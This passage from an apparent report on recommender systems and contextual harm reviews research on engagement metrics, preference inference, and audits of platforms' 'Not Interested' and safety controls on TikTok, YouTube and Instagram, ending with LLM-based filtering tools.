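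Choosing between a stricter and a looser detector requires a similar comparison, made on the additional items the looser one hides. Suppose a looser version of the abuse detector catches 800 cases instead of 600 but also flags 99,900 harmless suggestions. At 200 units of harm per case, it prevents 160,000 units of harm and loses 99,900 units of benefit, one unit for each harmless suggestion hidden, so it is better than no detector. But catching the extra 200 cases means hiding another 79,920 harmless suggestions. That loses about 400 units of benefit per extra case, more than the 200 units of harm prevented, so the site should keep the stricter version.

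Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. In a widely used dataset on German loans, the official costs were 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although the bank lends nothing in either case and its cash flow is the same. A site would make a similar mistake if it counted a good suggestion as a gain of 1 when shown and a loss of 1 when hidden. It would then value each good suggestion at 2, and its threshold would almost double.

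The loss from a wrong decision can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. With his other figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15 percent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4 percent. It can therefore be right to refuse a payment that is probably honest. This is harder to apply to a recommender, because a photograph does not come with a known value for *H*. That value depends on the recipient, so it may be no more identifiable than *y*.

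### When longer sessions mean unhappier users

How long people stay can mislead a company about whether it is benefiting or harming them, even if the company wants only to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest would rather the host took the bowl away.

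Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real preferences. Each item has a probability *m*, which they call its *moreishness*, of making the impulsive self go on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It has a probability *q* of still wanting more after each item, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. An item it wants is worth *v* on average, and the time spent on any item could have been worth *W* elsewhere.

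A session then has two parts. The user sees 1/(1 − *q*) wanted items on average, followed by *m*/(1 − *m*) unwanted ones, so

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*).

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the site altogether. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *q* | *m* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
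|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the average session doubles from 5 items to 10, but the user's benefit doubles in one row and halves in the other. A company that looks only at average session length cannot tell these cases apart. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow to 15 items and then drop to zero, because the user quits. This resembles the behaviour of people who use a site more than anyone they know and then delete their accounts.

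Long sessions aren't always a bad sign. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, the content that maximises session length is also close to the best for users. To find out which situation a site is in, they suggest collecting information that session lengths lack. The site could ask users how they felt after sessions of different lengths, check whether fewer people come back as sessions get longer, or insert a suggested break. If many users leave as soon as a break appears, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there.

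The model fits Jasmine Barnett's complaint about breakup videos better than it fits a sudden shock, because users in the model respond to the *average* value of the content. A feed where every item is worth 3 has the same average as one where 999 items in 1,000 are worth 4 and one, perhaps a rapist's face among the friend suggestions, is worth −996. Sessions are equally long in both feeds. The model also assumes that users do not change and that each item is independent of the last, so it leaves out habits and recovery.

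Later work examines what users and platforms can do about inconsistent preferences. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user can steer the system only by resisting content that grips her. If she wants calm music while she works, but lively songs keep her listening four times as long, she would have to turn down the lively songs more than three times in four before calm ones brought the platform more listening, and that much restraint would be hard for someone in the first weeks after a breakup.

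*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) is more hopeful. In its model, a platform greatly improves users' benefit, without ever measuring it, by first showing a mix of popular and niche items and learning from what people choose. Engagement also ends up close to its maximum if the platform gives enough weight to the future. This method relies on trying items out on users, which is reasonable for films, where a bad guess wastes an evening, but may itself cause harm when a single item can set off a panic attack.

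### Behaviour does not reveal preferences on its own

Kleinberg and colleagues decide in advance which self in their model has the real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such decision is unavoidable. They split a person's behaviour into two parts: a *reward function*, which says how much the person values each outcome, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

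A man opens a photograph of his ex-wife every night at eleven. He may enjoy it and be acting sensibly, he may hate it and reliably do the opposite of what is good for him, or he may not care and be following a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same clicks on every future night. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values.

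This limit differs from the one for users with identical records, where the site lacked a fact about one of the men. The proof shows that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not infer the person's preferences from that knowledge alone.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this does not solve the problem. Any sensible pair of planner and reward function can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and always acts against what he wants. The reversed pair needs only a few more symbols, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer "he loves the photograph" to "he hates it".

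They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than absurd ones such as the fixed routine. This argument is weaker, and they label it a conjecture. Human behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest way to produce it could still be a complicated account of someone's wants and biases. A similar argument would undermine physics, since one can always replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happened. The result about reversed preferences does not depend on the conjecture.

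To choose among the explanations, an observer needs *normative assumptions*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People make them about each other all the time. For example, a friend who hears the man crying over the photograph assumes that he is in pain. Even a survey depends on such an assumption, because ticking "this upset me" is also behaviour, and the company has to assume the answer is honest.

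The result still allows a site to predict that a user will block someone, complain or leave, because predicting behaviour does not require splitting it into wants and mistakes. Modest assumptions, such as that people who block someone do not want to see them, can also let a site infer a lot about what users want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies how much stays uncertain when an observer assumes a planner that may weigh the present and the future inconsistently, as many people do. Two reward functions are then indistinguishable if and only if that planner would turn both into the same behaviour. The remaining uncertainty can therefore be calculated, but the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the assumed planner matches the real one.

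### Inferring value from one trusted button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built a system on an explicit assumption of this kind and fitted it to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. They treated the value of a notification as a hidden yes-or-no quantity. They assumed the meaning of one action, pressing "See less often", which they took to mean that the user did not value the notification. They call such an action an *anchor*.

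A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps interpret other behaviour. Suppose that 10 percent of people who open a notification they do not value press the button, and that nobody else does. If 1,000 people open a notification and 30 press it, about 300 did not value the notification and about 700 did. The estimated probability that someone who opens a notification values it is therefore 70 percent. The same method can estimate how strongly replies, shares and viewing time indicate value, and the system can then rank by the estimated probability of value instead of by weights that engineers choose by hand.

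The calculation depends on three conditions. The button must carry information about value whatever else the user did. Pressing it must not cause any of the other recorded actions. And once someone has pressed it, knowing whether they had opened the notification first must not change the estimate of the notification's value.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers connected the actions. Before counting any behaviour, they set the probability of value at 50 percent. In their first realistic version, clicking on a notification lowered this to 32 percent. They realised that people often open a notification to see what it is before asking for fewer like it. After they added this connection, a click raised the probability to 65 percent, a reply to 93 percent and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95 percent.

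Nobody observes the 10 percent in the simplified example, so Milli and colleagues had to estimate the corresponding figure. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its software had chosen, and assumed that none of the random ones were valuable and half of the chosen ones were. They call this approach a heuristic that needs care. They also describe five kinds of evidence that could show whether the system measures value. They tested one of these by checking whether the actions relate to each other as expected. They did not compare the estimates with survey answers or report whether users were better off.

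For contextual harms, the weakest point is the assumption that the people harmed will press the button to mark a notification as unwanted as often as the system expects. If bereaved people are too upset to look for the button and press it for only 2 percent of unwanted notifications, 300 of these notifications produce 6 presses. A system that expects 10 percent would conclude that only 60 were unwanted. Lingering for more than 12 seconds counts as strong evidence of value, but a woman may linger because she has just recognised her attacker. A yes-or-no measure of value also puts boring and terrifying notifications in the same category, and it cannot represent a photograph that is both painful and precious.

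### Reducing harm when tastes change

These models treat what a person wants as fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, let it change in response to recommendations. In their model, a platform knows which items are harmful and never recommends them. The user either picks a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and chooses from everything on the internet, where the harmful items are. The chance of harm is therefore

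chance of ignoring the recommendations × harmful share of the user's own choices.

If tastes never change, recommendations cannot affect the second factor, so the platform minimises harm by making its recommendations as clickable as possible. Chee and colleagues prove that, in this case, adding a penalty for harm to the objective does not change the recommendations, however large the penalty. A company could therefore announce that its algorithm now takes harm into account and still recommend the same items.

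The result changes when each item a person consumes shifts their taste towards similar items. Suppose users accept violent but permitted thrillers 60 percent of the time and otherwise choose for themselves, and that watching many thrillers raises the harmful share of their own choices to 20 percent. The chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent. If they accept comedies only 55 percent of the time, but watching many comedies keeps the harmful share at 10 percent, the chance of harm is 0.45 × 0.1, or 4.5 percent. Comedies are now the safer recommendation, even though users accept them less often.

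Finding the best recommendations in this version is difficult. An obvious method is to choose the best items for the user's current taste, calculate how that taste will settle, and repeat. Chee and colleagues prove that the results can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible, because each step again leaves out the penalty for harm. Their own method accounts for the change in taste while choosing the items, but they cannot guarantee that it finds the best solution.

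The new method was tested on simulated users based on real film ratings. A film counted as harmful if the film site IMDb gave it the worst parental rating in any category, such as violence or profanity. For action films, the method had a 5.5 percent chance of harm and an 81 percent chance of a click, compared with 7.1 percent and 78 percent for a system that assumed fixed tastes. For fantasy films, it did no better than the repeated method. Because the users were simulated, the test shows only that the method works if tastes change in the way the model assumes.

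In that model, a taste can move only towards what the person consumes or back towards a fixed starting point. This could describe how breakup videos came to fill Jasmine Barnett's feed, but not how she recovered and stopped wanting them, because her life had changed and not just her viewing. In the model, harm is also a property of the item. Each user could be given a separate list of harmful items, with the same wedding video on a widow's list but not on her neighbour's. The mathematics would still work, but the platform would have to know what to put on each list.

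## Audits of the controls that platforms give users

A platform could learn which videos to stop showing a widow if she pressed "Not Interested" whenever one upset her. This would help only if the button changed what she saw afterwards. She cannot easily check whether it does, because her feed changes constantly anyway and she never sees the feed she would have had without pressing the button.

Researchers can estimate a control's effect with a *sock-puppet audit*, which tests a platform using scripted accounts that they run. In the simplest design, two accounts watch videos on one topic until it fills their feeds. One account then presses the button being tested whenever the topic appears, while the other does not, and the researchers count the videos on that topic in each feed.

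The second account is needed because a feed can drift even when nobody uses the button. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) describes an audit in which some accounts built up an interest in a topic and then only reloaded the homepage. The topic's share of their recommendations still rose by about a third on average, although so few accounts took part that this could be chance. If the drift was real, a button that kept the share steady would look useless in a before-and-after comparison, even though it had prevented a rise.

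### TikTok accounts with identical histories

Two accounts that follow the same script receive different videos, so their histories soon diverge. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this problem for TikTok's main feed by *cloning* accounts. They ran the app on simulated Android phones and recorded the data it sent to TikTok about what an account had watched and skipped. They then resent the data, altered to look as though it came from a new account, and TikTok's software treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos.

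To check the method, the researchers compared an account that had watched cooking videos with four clones of it. They fetched the next 200 videos for each account without registering any as watched or skipped. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three new accounts did.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo decided which videos were on the topic by reading their descriptions, hashtags and similar text. It agreed with the majority of four human judges about 95 percent of the time, though it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

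1. **Building an interest.** An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. **Signalling disinterest.** The researchers made four clones of the account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
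3. **Continuing or stopping.** One account from each pair carried on as before. The other started watching the topic again.

TikTok quickly adapted its recommendations to each account's interest. By the end of the first phase, it had shown the cooking account 89 cooking videos out of 200, the betting account 89 betting videos and the fitness account 76 fitness videos. Accounts that skipped every video received 17 cooking videos and three each on fitness and betting.

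Kaplan and colleagues measured how much each signal reduced a topic in a smaller preliminary test, which covered only cooking and included two clones that kept watching:

| What the two accounts did | Cooking videos out of 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking | 122 (30.5%) | |
| Skipped everything | 64 (16%) | 47.5% |
| Marked cooking "Not Interested" | 19 (4.75%) | 84.4% |

The accounts that used the button ended up seeing about as much cooking content as accounts that had never shown an interest in it. That is a good result for someone who is bored with cooking. But if the button had the same effect on wedding videos, a widow who used it would still see them as often as someone who had never shown an interest in them, when she may want to see none.

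In the main experiment, both signals reduced the topic's share of the videos over time. The button worked better than skipping by a statistically significant margin in three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs. The two signals may still have differed in the other five runs, because when a topic makes up about 10 percent of the videos, a test of this size can detect only differences of more than about 5 percentage points.

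The button may also be more effective than the experiment suggests. The accounts watched each video before rejecting it, and TikTok usually treats watching as a sign of interest. Pressing the button immediately might have a stronger effect, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test this.

### When the accounts started watching again

Kaplan and colleagues counted a *relapse* when an account that had resumed watching the topic received significantly more of it than its twin, which was still skipping or rejecting it.

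| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

With only five runs per topic, the difference between fitness and betting could be chance.

These results are easy to misread because the relapsing accounts had not only stopped pressing the button but also begun to watch every video on the topic that TikTok offered them. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* opens by reporting that rejected topics may return "within minutes after stopping", and mentions the renewed watching only much later. The paper's abstract omits it. No account stopped pressing the button and then skipped videos on the topic, so the experiment cannot show whether a rejected topic returns when the user shows no new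 interest in it.

Whether the return of a topic is a failure depends on why the user rejected it. Suppose a man rejects cooking videos while he is on a strict diet, then finishes the diet and watches every recipe he sees. He would probably be annoyed if TikTok kept withholding them. A recovering gambler who rejects betting videos and then watches several in a weak moment needs TikTok to keep withholding them, because he rejected them to protect himself from such moments. Both men leave the same record of rejections followed by views.

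TikTok therefore has to decide which signal takes priority. Later viewing is a good reason to override "Not Interested" if the user was expressing a passing taste, but not if he was giving a standing instruction, which only he should be able to withdraw. TikTok could offer a separate button for each, which would let the gambler make a lasting choice.

Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a company whose button does not work as promised is using a "dark pattern" (a deceptive design) and violating the EU's Digital Services Act. The relapses are weak evidence for this charge because TikTok, according to the article, describes the button as a way to signal that a user no longer wants to see specific content, and this description doesn't specify how long the signal lasts. TikTok did not reply to the publication's request for comment.

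Five relapses followed use of the button and 11 followed skipping, which suggests that TikTok gives a deliberate rejection more lasting weight. But the accounts that had used the button often began the third phase with less of the topic in their feeds, so they had fewer videos on it to watch, which could also explain the difference. Comparing each account with a new one that started watching the topic at the same time would help separate the two explanations. If the topic filled both feeds equally fast, the earlier rejections would have had no lasting effect.

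### Skipping by real TikTok users

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that real people, unlike scripted accounts, have several interests, use more of the app's features and may not reject a topic so persistently. They also point out that a statistically significant change can still fall short of what users expect, so their results do not contradict people who say the button does nothing for them.

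The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) reports that The Washington Post instead studied real viewing histories, shared by nearly 900 American users and containing 14.8 million videos. For each mental health video, the Post counted how many others the user received in the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it, then compared the results for videos the user watched and videos they skipped. On average, it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of one fully watched mental health video, compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics.

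If these effects add up, a user has to skip more than 69 percent of the mental health videos she sees before TikTok shows her fewer of them, compared with 57 percent for cat videos. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its system works. The Post also did not assign people at random to watch or skip. Someone having a bad week might both watch more mental health videos and search for more, which would make the effect of watching look larger than it is.

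Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that TikTok was "bombarding" her with videos about her symptoms and that pressing "Not Interested" no longer seemed to work. She stopped using the app for a time. The cooking results don't show whether she was right, because the button may work less well for a topic that is harder to get rid of by skipping. TikTok also has a "Manage Topics" menu, where users can choose to see more or less of 12 topics before videos about them appear, but mental health is not one of them.

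### Conflicting results on YouTube

In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls on real people for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned those with the button to five groups. In four groups, pressing it triggered one of YouTube's own controls, and in the fifth it sent nothing to YouTube. Differences between the groups could therefore be attributed to the controls rather than to the kind of people who use them.

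Research assistants then looked at about 40,000 pairs, each made up of a video that someone had rejected and one that YouTube recommended to the same person later. If the two were too similar, they counted the second as a "bad recommendation". Mozilla reported the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented. Liu and colleagues tested the same controls with scripted accounts in August 2022 and reached a very different ranking:

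| YouTube control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Reduction of the topic on the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" was the least effective control in Mozilla's study but the most effective in Liu and colleagues', probably in part because the accounts behaved differently. Each of Liu and colleagues' accounts watched 40 videos on one subject, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion. The accounts that tested a control then used only that control for 40 rounds to try to remove the subject from their recommendations. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked and went on using YouTube, and some may have watched similar videos afterwards.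 If so, "Not interested" can work well for a user who rejects one subject consistently, but does little as people ordinarily use it.

The 88 percent figure also applies only to the homepage. None of the controls significantly reduced the topic in the list beside a playing video, and Mozilla also found weaker effects there. Liu and colleagues think this list depends more on the current video than on the user's past activity. Someone who opens one breakup video might therefore see more of them beside it, even if she has repeatedly rejected the topic.

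"Don't recommend channel" should be the easiest control to check because its instruction is exact. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that the rejected channel supplied about 0.4 percent of later recommendations when the study's button did nothing and about 0.1 percent when it triggered this control. Some volunteers may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case in which it was still recommended.

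The same chapter reports that bad recommendations became rarer over time across all volunteers, even in the group whose button did nothing, and that the controls did not become significantly more or less effective. These results qualify the claim on Mozilla's summary page that bad recommendations "resurfaced over time", which the page illustrates with one user's feed filling with medical horror stories for months.

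YouTube replied that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a spokeswoman said, "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair answer to some of Mozilla's criticism, since Mozilla counted a similar video from another channel as a failure even though YouTube had not promised to block it. But it does not help a user who rejects footage of a war and expects to see less of the war. Tubefilter (2022) adds that the volunteers may not represent YouTube's users and that Mozilla's browser competes with Google's. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair even if the volunteers are unrepresentative, though people who install such an extension may still respond differently from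 others.

### Audits of safety tools, feed options and resets

Other recent audits cover more controls but measure less about each one. In 2025 Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, tested 47 of the 53 safety tools that Meta listed for teenagers on Instagram, and university researchers checked the results (Fairplay, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, 2025). The testers rated 64 percent ineffective and found that 17 percent worked as described, according to Molly Rose Foundation's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children*. Meta told TIME that the report was "deeply subjective" and reflected a misunderstanding of how the tools work.

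A larger audit in 2026, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, covered Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and reported that 51 of 86 child safety tools failed. The researchers failed tools that were hard to find in the settings as well as tools that did not work, and they classed nine as missing because they could not trigger them, according to Egypt Independent. Counting a hidden tool as a failure makes sense if the aim is to protect a 14-year-old, but a count that combines hidden and broken tools cannot show whether engineers should fix the software or the menu.

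The official audits required by the Digital Services Act are weaker on this point. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, read the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which accounting firms wrote for the platforms. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram checked that users could find and change their recommender options. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after a change and concluded that the options influenced them, but did not say by how much. TikTok's auditors admitted they lacked the evidence to tell whether changing an option had properly altered the recommendations throughout the audit period. TikTok received a negative conclusion, although its auditors' report was more candid than those of the platforms that passed. Solarova and colleagues want official audits to include simulated users, as the academic ones do.

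A reset is a more drastic control. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a test of one on Instagram, which has offered it since. The reset clears the recommendations in a user's main feed, short videos and Explore page, but Fortune (2024) reports that it does not delete the user's data. TikTok has a similar option. Independent researchers do not appear to have published a test of how well either reset works. On TikTok, they could clone an account whose feed is full of breakup videos, reset one copy, and have both it and a new account watch a single breakup video. If TikTok then showed the reset account many more breakup videos than the new one, it would probably still be using the old history. Even a reset that worked perfectly would remove recommendations that the user liked.

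### Subjects that only the user can recognise

Cooking is easy to audit because four people judging the same videos almost always agreed on which ones were about it, and software could do nearly as well from the text alone. No outsider could reliably label "anything that recalls my ex-husband". Mozilla's audit came closer to this problem because its volunteers rejected videos for their own reasons, but its assistants, not the volunteers, judged which recommendations were similar to the rejected videos. Suppose a woman rejects a video of a lakeside wedding because her ex-husband proposed to her at that lake. The assistants would count a video of a church wedding as a bad recommendation and miss one of a fishing trip on the lake. An accurate audit would have to ask the woman herself, which might mean showing her videos that upset her.

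Scripted accounts also feel no distress, so an audit can count unwanted videos but not measure how each one affects a person. In the preliminary cooking test, the two accounts that used "Not Interested" were still shown 19 cooking videos between them, and watched each one before rejecting it. Nine or ten unwanted cooking videos per account are a small nuisance, but the same number about stillbirth could be unbearable for a woman who has just lost a baby, even if the button kept another 50 out of her feed.

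Most of these controls work only after the user has seen something painful and found the right button. On TikTok, "Not Interested" appears when someone presses and holds a video or opens the "Share" menu. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and estimated that 44 percent of adult YouTube users in the United States did not know about the site's "Not interested" button. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it to remove those recommendations.

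Together, these figures give a rough estimate of the button's effect across all users. If everyone who had ever used it did so as persistently as the scripted accounts, it would remove about 0.56 × 0.83 × 0.88, or 41 percent, of unwanted homepage recommendations. With Mozilla's figure of 11 percent for the button's effect, it would remove about 5 percent. A more visible button would help. Volunteers who could see Mozilla's one-click button gave about twice as much feedback as those who had only YouTube's menus, although the difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla excluded the heaviest users.

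None of these experiments tested Facebook's friend suggestions or Memories, which caused many of the reported incidents. Researchers can copy a viewing history, but to test what happens after a divorce they would need accounts with relatives, mutual friends and years of photographs. The setting that excludes a person from Memories would be easier to test. Researchers could fill an account with old pictures of a consenting colleague, exclude that person and count how often their face still appeared. This would show whether the setting works, but not whether a survivor could find it.

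## Experiments with systems given more context

A widow can use a "Not Interested" button to reject a wedding video, but not to explain that she dreads weddings this year and still wants to see her niece's. The strongest case for technical tuning is that software can now accept such an explanation. A language model can compare a sentence about a person's life with a post, so a site doesn't have to infer everything from clicks. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscomfortFilter, a tool built on this principle and tested on a working website.

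### What users wanted to tell the software

The researchers first interviewed 15 people for about an hour each about recommendations that had made them uncomfortable and what a better tool would do. One woman had searched for adult products once, out of curiosity, and kept seeing them afterwards. A man who watched horror during the day found it awful at night. His case is an especially clear example of contextual harm, since only the time of day made the videos unwelcome. Seven participants said platforms promoted uncomfortable material because it kept people engaged.

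Thirteen of the 15 people found the options behind "Not Interested" too vague to express their reasons. Twelve disliked not knowing whether their feedback had any effect, and 11 worried that something they wanted to hide for a while would disappear for good.

Thirteen participants preferred to state their wishes in ordinary language, but ten said they would struggle to do so unprompted. All of them thought it would help to first see what the platform seemed to have inferred about them, so the researchers built the tool around that.

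### How a conversation becomes a filter

DiscomfortFilter is a browser extension, which changes a web page after the site has sent it and before the user sees it. It needs no cooperation from the site. It works like this:

1. The tool records which recommendations the user clicks. It pairs each clicked item with one that appeared beside it and that the user ignored, and a language model suggests why the user preferred the first.
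2. The model reduces these reasons to features, such as "family conflict" or "travel". The tool links the features of ignored items to those of chosen ones and uses PageRank, the method with which Google first ranked web pages, to order them from most to least liked.
3. A chatbot describes the resulting profile, and the user tells it what is wrong or unwelcome.
4. The tool drafts a filtering rule from the conversation, or a change to an existing rule. The user can edit the draft, and it takes effect only when the user confirms it.
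5. The model checks every new recommendation against the active rules, and the tool removes any that match.
6. The tool logs what it removed and why. The user can discuss this log with the chatbot to correct a rule.

The check in the fifth step consists of three questions to the model: what topics the item might relate to, what topics the rule might relate to, and whether, based on those two answers alone, the user should be spared the item. The first two questions include a warning not to stretch the topics too far.

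One participant saw in her profile that the site had listed her as interested in conflicts between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, a subject she had searched for. She added a rule against it. She later saw in the log that the tool had also removed material about a novel she liked, so she added an exception for fiction, a distinction that a "Not Interested" button could not have recorded.

Some context can still get lost when a conversation becomes a rule. In an example from Liu, Li and colleagues, a user tells the chatbot that she doesn't want horror late at night, but the resulting rule is "I do not want to see content containing horror elements," which leaves out the time of day. Each rule has a switch, so she could turn this one on every evening and off every morning, but then she would be supplying the context herself.

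### A week on Zhihu

Twenty-four people aged 22 to 35 used the tool for a week on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. Twenty-two of them already browsed Zhihu's recommendations for more than half an hour a day. The tool processed an average of 1,093 items per person and removed 124. Participants accepted 93.8 percent of the rules and changes it drafted, and all of them preferred the tool to Zhihu's own "Not Interested" button.

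To measure the tool's errors, the researchers had each person judge ten items it had removed and ten it had left in place. Of the 240 removed items, 173 were unwanted, a precision of 72.1 percent. The tool had removed 173 of the 205 unwanted items in the sample, which the researchers report as a recall of 84.4 percent.

The second figure is too flattering, because half of the sample consisted of removed items, while in the real feeds the tool removed only about one item in nine. Among the 240 items left in place, 32 were unwanted, or 13.3 percent. Applying both error rates to an average participant's week gives this estimate:

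| | Removed | Left in place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 89 | 129 | 218 |
| Not unwanted | 35 | 840 | 875 |
| Total | 124 | 969 | 1,093 |

On these numbers, the tool caught 89 of 218 unwanted items, or about 41 percent, which is far short of five in six. The unwanted share of what people saw still fell from about 20 percent to 13 percent, a real improvement. The estimate is rough because participants chose the items themselves, perhaps not at random. They may also have counted some items as misses without ever having written a rule about them.

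Most of the wrong removals came from what the researchers call false association, in which the model links an item to a rule too loosely. Seven participants noticed this. The model was Qwen2-72B, from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. A better model would help less with unwanted items that no rule mentioned.

The tool removed a smaller share of items as the days went by. Liu, Li and colleagues think Zhihu adapted because people could no longer click on what the tool had hidden. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, and people tend to write a rule when a subject appears most often, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

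The experiment with random controls showed that satisfaction with a control is weak evidence that it works. The researchers partly addressed this by also testing a mock version that removed nothing or removed items at random. Users quickly noticed and complained, but the researchers give no figures for this trial. They also didn't measure distress or recruit people who were grieving or afraid of someone. The study is good evidence that a written rule can express what a button cannot, but much weaker evidence that it would protect people in those situations.

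### Films and stories with content warnings

A filter needs data on what an item contains as well as what the user wants to avoid. Volunteers have already described many films and stories for this purpose. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) combined such descriptions with records of what people liked.

The first dataset combines 22.9 million film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, where users vote on 137 questions about each film, such as whether a parent dies. A film gets a warning if at least 75 percent of the votes are "Yes". The second dataset covers 306,111 stories from Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, with 45.9 million "kudos" (the site's likes) and 36 kinds of warning, including childbirth and miscarriage.

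Kovacs and colleagues used the data to ask whether personalised recommendations expose people to more sensitive material. For each user and warning, they calculated

amplification = (share of the top 100 recommendations with the warning / share of the user's history with the warning) − 1.

If 8 percent of the films a woman has liked contain the death of a parent, and 6 of her 100 recommendations do, the amplification is 6/8 − 1, or −25 percent. The study compared a standard personalised method on each dataset with two simple alternatives, recommending the most popular items and recommending items at random. For 1,000 randomly chosen users of each site, the personalised method amplified warnings the least. It generally recommended a smaller share of items with warnings than the users' histories contained.

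This is evidence against the view that personalisation always pushes people towards painful material. It is preliminary, as Kovacs and colleagues say, and the film results need careful interpretation because about 79 percent of the possible pairs of film and warning had received no votes. If the personalised method favoured obscure films, those films could contain painful material that nobody had recorded.

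The measure is also poorly suited to contextual harm because it takes a person's history as the standard. A man who watched many films about dying fathers before his own father died may want none now, but a system that repeated his old proportions would get a perfect score of zero. The measure can also mislead when a person has always avoided a subject. The formula cannot divide by zero, so the researchers add one invented item with the warning to that person's history. Suppose a woman has liked 49 stories, none of them about miscarriage. With the invented story, miscarriage makes up one in 50 of her stories, or 2 percent. If one of her 100 recommendations is then about a miscarriage, the measure records a 50 percent fall, although her actual exposure has risen from zero.

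The datasets are more promising as a source of labels. A bereaved daughter could ask a film service to leave out films in which a parent dies, and strangers who had watched those films would already have labelled them. Kovacs and colleagues favour this use, which lets people choose what to avoid without banning the films. Volunteers don't label friends' photographs in this way, so a social network has to use a model to recognise what a user wants to avoid.

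### Feed controls that accept written instructions

Several of Meta's apps now let people type what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes "Your Algorithm", a feature that launched for Reels in the United States in December 2025 and also covered the main feed by June 2026. The feature shows users an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations. They can type in topics to see more or less of, and each change applies throughout the app.

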